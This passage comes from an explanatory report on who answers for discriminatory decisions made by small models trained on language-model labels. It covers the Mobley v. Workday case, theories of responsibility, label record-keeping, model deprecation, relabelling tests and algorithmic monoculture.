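*Mobley v. Workday*, a hiring case, is the main American test of whether liability can extend beyond the organisation that uses the software. Derek Mobley and other job applicants accuse Workday, whose software employers use to screen candidates, of discriminating on grounds including race, age and disability. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed part of the case to proceed on the theory that Workday acted as its customers' agent.

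The judge's reasoning depended on what the software did. She found it plausible that employers had delegated their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates, according to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*. JD Supra quotes her warning that an artificial distinction between software and human decision-makers could "potentially gut anti-discrimination laws". Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers' Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024) notes that the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law had also argued that Workday could be liable.

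The agent theory covers more than treating Workday as an employment agency would have. Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII* explains that the judge distinguished employment agencies, which answer for failing to refer people for jobs, from an employer's agents, which can answer for the employer's own functions, such as hiring.

On June 22, 2026, the judge rejected most of Workday's challenges to the plaintiffs' revised claims. Fellows (2026), in *The Workday AI litigation moves forward*, reports that one surviving theory alleges that the software may rely on proxies such as employment gaps, which can be connected with disability or illness. The alleged problem resembles the misreading of the warehouse worker's contracts.

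Workday's latest defence rests on how many organisations are involved. In November 2026 it asked the judge to stop applicants from suing as a group and described itself as a vendor that "made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday says that two companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and that each employer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings.

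More than 15,000 people have joined the age-discrimination part of the case, but Workday says there is no evidence that its AI ever scored most of them. It argues that applicants report the same rejections and silence from nearly 500 employers that did not use a disputed feature as from the 112 that did. Workday also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data obtained for the case contain no ages. No court has yet decided whether Workday discriminated, and a hearing is set for March 9, 2027.

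A ruling against Workday would be a warning to vendors of small screening models that they could be liable too. It would be less relevant to lending, where the test is whether a company participated in a credit decision, and less relevant still to the provider of a labelling model. Workday's software allegedly screened the applicants who are suing, whereas a labelling model would only have judged earlier applicants. Employers or lenders could hardly have delegated to it decisions about people it never assessed.

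### Four theories and one refused loan

One view is that the lender should answer for everything. The warehouse worker deals only with the lender and can't be expected to know who wrote a prompt. The lender chose to train on a language model's labels and saved money by doing so. It can also bargain with vendors and buy insurance, which she can't.

The lender could have found the mistake, because it had the old files and reading 200 of them would have exposed it. The usual objection, that an organisation should not be punished for errors it could not have found, therefore does not apply to the lender. It is stronger for a small credit union that bought a finished model from a vendor that refused to disclose its labels. Even then, the credit union could have tested the model on its own applicants or chosen another product. It makes sense for the credit union to answer to the worker and then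 try to recover the cost from the vendor. But if the contract caps the vendor's liability at a few hundred dollars, the vendor has little reason to improve its labels.

On another view, responsibility depends on how much control each party had. The prompt writer could have prevented the error with one sentence about consecutive contracts, and the builder could have caught it by checking a sample of labels. The provider had far less control because it knew neither the policy nor the applicants. It would deserve more blame if it had known that its model often misread employment contracts and had advertised the model for lending anyway.

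This view explains well who should change their work, but an organisation could use it to avoid responsibility by giving up control. A lender that bought a sealed model and forbade its staff to override the score would have chosen to control very little. The view works only if it also counts control that the lender could reasonably have kept.

In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described how responsibility can disappear. Her first explanation was the problem of *many hands*, in which so many people contribute to a system that no one person seems to be at fault. The refused loan could easily look like an example, since the provider's model was accurate on average, the prompt quoted the policy word for word, the builder matched the labels closely, the lender checked overall accuracy and the officer followed the score.

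But several people missed a check they could have made, so there can be fault without a single culprit. Nissenbaum's other explanations also fit the case. People accept software faults as inevitable, they blame the computer, and software companies claim the rights of ownership while disclaiming liability. A lender that told the worker "the AI labelled it" would be blaming the computer, and the providers' liability caps are a modern form of those disclaimers. One of her remedies was strict liability, which does not require proof of fault, for software that seriously affects people. This leads back to the first view, because the worker could hold one organisation to account without reconstructing the whole chain.

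The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when an automated system fails, people often blame the nearest human operator, even if that person had little control over it. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the driver. Elish applied the term to operators because the blame they take protects the technology's reputation.

The loan officer is in this position. Her name is on the refusal, and the bank statements that contradicted the score were in the file. If she had only two minutes per application and needed a manager's permission to override the score, blaming her would protect the people who built the process. If she had enough time, could override the score herself and had been warned about agency workers, she would share the responsibility.

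People often miss a proxy even when a chart displays it, as Goyal and colleagues found when women's colleges were a proxy for gender. Requiring human review can therefore make the reviewer a crumple zone, blamed for the system's errors, if nobody checks what the reviewer is able to notice and change. The prompt writer can be blamed in the same way, and may be a junior employee copying out a policy that senior staff left vague.

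The lender should therefore answer to the worker and correct its decision about her, while the parties that control the process should repair it and share the cost. This is also more practical because she can challenge the refusal without waiting for five parties to agree about a prompt.

If the lender approved her loan, it would still be responsible for the other applicants affected by the same mistake. The earlier audit found that 64 steady agency workers had been wrongly failed, 8 of them in group A. A discrimination claim based on group B's disadvantage would not help those 8. If the lender accepts that the label was wrong, it should review all 64 refusals and those of agency workers outside the audit sample, whether or not the applicants complained.

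## Keeping records and watching the model after launch

To review every refusal that the agency mistake caused, the lender has to know which labels contained the mistake and which versions of the small model were trained on them. Nobody can work this out from the small model, which holds only weights, so the lender has to record it when it makes the labels.

### The label record

Each labelling run, meaning one batch of cases and one fixed prompt, needs its own record. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives researchers a template for this record, a short text file that lists the model, its version and its settings. The file also lists where to find the prompts, the scoring rules, the raw outputs and the cases set aside for checking. The labelling scripts read this file, so the record is less likely to differ from what happened.

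For decisions about people, the record should also cover human overrides, known leanings and the person who accepted the labels. This invented example shows what the lender might write after correcting its prompt and relabelling the agency workers' applications:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Run | Steady income, run 2, 9 June 2026. Replaces run 1 for the 2,000 applications that mention an agency |
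| Rule | Lending policy, clause 4, version of 5 January 2026 |
| Labelling model | Provider, full model name and dated version (10 February 2026) |
| Settings | Temperature 0, reasoning off, one answer per application |
| Prompt | Full text in prompt-07.txt. New sentence: "Treat consecutive contracts as continuous income if wages arrived every month." If in doubt, answer "unclear" |
| Cases | 2,000 application numbers, with the exact text sent for each |
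| Raw verdicts | 1,530 yes, 440 no, 30 unclear |
| Human overrides | 41 labels: 30 unclear cases decided, 11 verdicts reversed. Reviewer, date and reason stored for each |
| Check | Fresh human-labelled sample: 6 of 150 steady earners wrongly failed (4%) |
| Known leanings | Still fails seasonal workers too often (7 of 20 checked) |
| Accepted by | R. Osei, head of credit policy, 16 June 2026. Valid until 31 December 2026 or the next change to clause 4 |
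| Used in | Small model version 3, threshold 0.5, live since 1 July 2026 |

Temperature controls how random a model's answers are, and setting it to 0 makes them as repeatable as the provider's system allows. The record should include the exact text of each case because presenting the same facts in a different layout can change the label.

The lender should store the raw verdicts separately from the final labels. If an override replaced the model's answer, a later auditor could not tell whether the model or the reviewer had made a mistake. A leaning is worth recording even if nobody corrects it, so that the next auditor knows where to look.

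To test the record, the lender can ask someone who did not work on the project to trace one refused application. That person should be able to find the version of the small model that was used, the labels behind its largest weights, the prompt that produced those labels and the name of whoever accepted them. The lender should keep the record for as long as any model trained on the labels is in use, or longer if the law requires it. This means storing applicants' personal details for years, so few people should have access to them.

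### Existing formats

Existing documentation formats cover parts of this record, but builders usually have to add the details of machine-made labels themselves. The best-known format is the *datasheet*, which Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2021. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), it covers a dataset's purpose, contents, collection, preprocessing and labelling, uses, distribution and maintenance. A builder could describe the labelling model in the section on labelling, but *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) argues that the existing categories are inadequate for data work that involves large language models.

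A *model card* similarly documents a trained model. The template quoted in *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) covers the developer, date, version, type of model and training method. A card for the small model could include the labelling run under the training method. The same paper cites studies that found such documents were often inconsistent or incomplete.

Croissant is a machine-readable format for describing datasets, and an extension adds 20 attributes about responsible use. *CroissantMiner* (2026) notes that the descriptions that hosting platforms generate cover only the structure of the data files, so a person has to add where the labels came from.

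American banks have a new format, the data "nutrition label", which recommends a structured way to evaluate the quality of data used in AI. The Financial Services Sector Coordinating Council wrote it with the bank PNC and released it in March 2026 (ABA Banking Journal, *FSSCC releases additional AI resources for financial institutions*, 2026). *Do banks need a nutrition label for their AI model data* (Crosman, 2026) reports that the idea was "starting to take off" by September. The ABA Banking Journal's summary does not mention machine-made labels, so a bank that adopts the format should check whether it has a field for them and add one if necessary.

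Health care has the clearest place for these records. *AI Transparency on FHIR*, a guide to a standard for exchanging health records, describes a simple tag for data that AI helped to produce and a fuller record that can add the system's name and version, the prompts, the patient data the system received and any human review. The guide does not require the fuller record for every tagged item, so a hospital that kept only the tag would know that AI had influenced an urgency level but not which model or prompt was used.

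### When the provider withdraws the labelling model

The labelling model may become unavailable while the small model is still making decisions. *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes a notice that the August 2025 version of GPT-5 will shut down on December 11, 2026, with GPT-5.5 as the recommended replacement. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. Requests to a retired model fail.

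After that, the lender cannot rerun its old prompt to see how the model would have judged a case, so the verdicts it saved are the only remaining evidence. An organisation that runs an open model on its own machines can avoid this by keeping a copy of the model.

The forum thread also shows why a record should include the model's dated version. A developer asks whether the short name "gpt-5-mini" will still work after the dated version behind it shuts down, and which model it would then refer to. If a record contains only the short name, that name could later refer to a model that never processed the cases.

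The small model keeps the judgments of the model version that labelled its training data. Later faults or improvements in the provider's model don't affect it. For example, a small model trained on GPT-3.5's hiring labels could still favour white applicants years after newer models had stopped doing so or, as Gao and colleagues found, had begun to show the opposite bias.

### When to relabel

The withdrawal of the labelling model is not in itself a reason to replace a small model that still works. Better reasons are:

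- The rule changes, or policy staff settle a question that it left open.
- The error rate on recent human-labelled cases exceeds a limit set before launch, either overall or in one group.
- Successful appeals or staff overrides cluster on one kind of case.
- Many new cases contain words or values that were rare in the training data, such as a new payment service or new slang.
- Someone discovers a fault in the version of the labelling model that supplied the labels.
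- The acceptance date in the record has passed.

The limit on errors should allow for chance. Suppose the small model wrongly fails 8% of steady earners, and each month reviewers check 200 steady earners chosen at random from both passed and failed applications. If the lender sets the alarm at 12%, it will get a false alarm about one month in 50. If the true rate rises to 18%, the alarm will almost certainly go off within a month. A gap that opens in a small group will take longer to detect.

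### Comparing old and new labels

Anthropic advises customers to test replacement models on their own tasks well before the retirement date. A builder should use that time to run the old and new models on the same cases, including recent ones.

Suppose the lender compares the two versions on 2,000 applications, and reviewers judge every case on which they differ without knowing which version gave which label:

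| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Changed from fail to pass | 60 | 30 |
| Changed from pass to fail | 10 | 20 |
| New label right | 58 | 22 |
| Old label right | 12 | 28 |

In total, 90 labels changed from fail to pass and 30 changed the other way. McNemar's test, introduced earlier for pairs of applicants, also works for pairs of labels:

χ² = (|90 − 30| − 1)² / 120 ≈ 29

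This is far above the usual limit of 3.84, so the new version passes more people. But if 60 labels had changed in each direction, χ² would have been close to zero even though 120 applicants had a different label. The lender therefore needs to look at the changed cases as well as the test result.

In this example, the new version makes 40 fewer mistakes overall, but all of the improvement is in group A, where it makes 46 fewer. In group B it makes 6 more, a difference small enough to be chance. The pass rate rises by 5 percentage points in group A and 1 point in group B, so the gap between the groups changes by 4 points. Before switching, the lender should find out which of group B's applications the new version gets wrong.

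Running the old version twice helps reviewers interpret such a table, because it shows how many labels change when the model stays the same. Reviewers should also read a random sample of the cases on which both versions agree, because the label they share may be wrong.

The lender then has to compare the small models, since a changed label may not change any decisions. It can train one copy on each set of labels and let the new copy score live applications for a few weeks while the old one still makes the decisions. It should keep the old copy in case it has to switch back.

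### Mistakes that never come back

After launch, the small model's decisions affect which of its mistakes the organisation hears about. Suppose the lender's model wrongly passes 300 applicants in a year and wrongly fails 600. Some of the 300 will miss payments, and staff will notice. The 600 get no loan, so they have no repayment record with this lender. If the lender corrects only the mistakes it sees, the model will become stricter each year, even though wrongful refusals are twice as common.

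The problem gets worse if the lender retrains the small model on that model's past decisions. Its refusals then become labels, and the misreading of agency contracts starts to look like the lender's established practice. The record should therefore show whether each label came from a person, a language model or an earlier small model.

Lending to a small random sample of refused applicants, as suggested earlier, would provide some of the missing outcomes. If the lender approves 2% of refusals this way, about 12 of the 600 will get loans, and each will represent 50 people. That is too few for a precise estimate. If decisions follow a written rule, such as two years' steady income, reviewers can instead check a random sample of refused files against it, which takes only their time.

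Other fields need different checks. A platform's users can't report a post they never see, so moderators should review a random sample of removals as well as appeals. A hospital can't delay patients at random to see what happens, but a second nurse can rate some patients without seeing the model's score.

Competitors can also expose a lender's mistakes. If one lender refuses an agency worker and another approves her, and she repays, her credit history is evidence that the refusal was wrong. This works only if the two lenders judge her differently.

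### When many organisations use the same labelling model

*Algorithmic monoculture* means that many organisations rely on the same or similar algorithms. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) describes the common concern that a shared algorithm could lock some applicants out of a whole market. If five lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of good applicants, all five refuse only one good applicant in 100,000 when their mistakes are unrelated, but one in ten when they make the same mistakes.

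Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, were the first to define this effect mathematically, for individuals and then for groups. They point out that some people deserve to be rejected everywhere, such as would-be lawyers who have not passed the bar exam. A count of people rejected everywhere can therefore include correct decisions as well as mistakes.

The best real-world evidence comes from *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), which studied about 4 million applications to 156 employers that all used the vendor pymetrics. Applicants played online games, and pymetrics scored them with classifiers trained to tell an employer's current staff from random people in the vendor's database by how they played. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4% got a negative recommendation for all ten, more than chance would produce.

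The researchers then ran a random sample of applicants through hundreds of the vendor's models. Applicants would have had to apply for 25 positions to bring their risk of being rejected for all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. In an earlier experiment with 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large companies, which did not share a single screening system, rejection everywhere was about as common as independent decisions would predict.

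The study shows that small models from a common source can reject the same people even when they are trained separately. However, no language model labelled the data for those classifiers, and the vendor reused each applicant's game results for up to 330 days, which probably explains part of the overlap.

Choosing different labelling models may not prevent this, because language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models chose the same wrong answer more often, even when they came from different companies.

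Newer tests support this. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) tested 15 models on questions about Colombian law and reports that those that answered wrongly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models forecast the answers to 568 questions, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.77. The correlation between human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3.

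Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each employer used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 employers, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the rankings had been random and independent. All the employers were filling the same job, so some of the applicants without interviews were probably unsuitable.

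These tests measured language models, and nobody seems to have measured the overlap between small models trained on their labels. Different policies, prompts and thresholds could make the small models less alike. But training tends to average out random errors and keep systematic ones, so the remaining mistakes may be ones that different labelling models share.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that the worry about exclusion is overstated. With 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people go without a job whether or not employers share an algorithm. If all employers rank candidates the same way, then once one firm hires its first choice, the runner-up becomes the first choice at the next. Sharing an algorithm changes who is left out, and a single algorithm may be easier to check for discrimination.

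Their argument is less convincing for loans and posts. Lenders have limited money but, unlike employers, no fixed number of places to fill, so a lender that refuses everyone below a threshold may lend less. Platforms have no quota of posts to keep. Hedden and Raghavan accept that when every firm applies the same fixed threshold, a candidate's chances are worse under a shared algorithm. They also accept that a single algorithm tends to favour familiar kinds of candidates, so employers learn less about unfamiliar ones. Lenders would similarly have fewer repayment records with which to detect a shared mistake.

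No one knows how many lenders, hospitals or platforms share a labelling model. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) says monocultures are increasingly common in high-stakes screening, partly because few organisations can afford to build their own systems. But a shared labelling model is harder to detect than a shared vendor. Two lenders could buy small models from competing vendors without learning that the same language model had labelled the data for both.

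The American campaign group Better Markets has asked the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, to call for sector-wide monitoring of model concentration. If lenders kept label records, a supervisor could list and count the labelling models. It could also send the same fictitious applications to several lenders' small models and check whether every model rejects the same applications more often than the lenders' separate refusal rates would predict.
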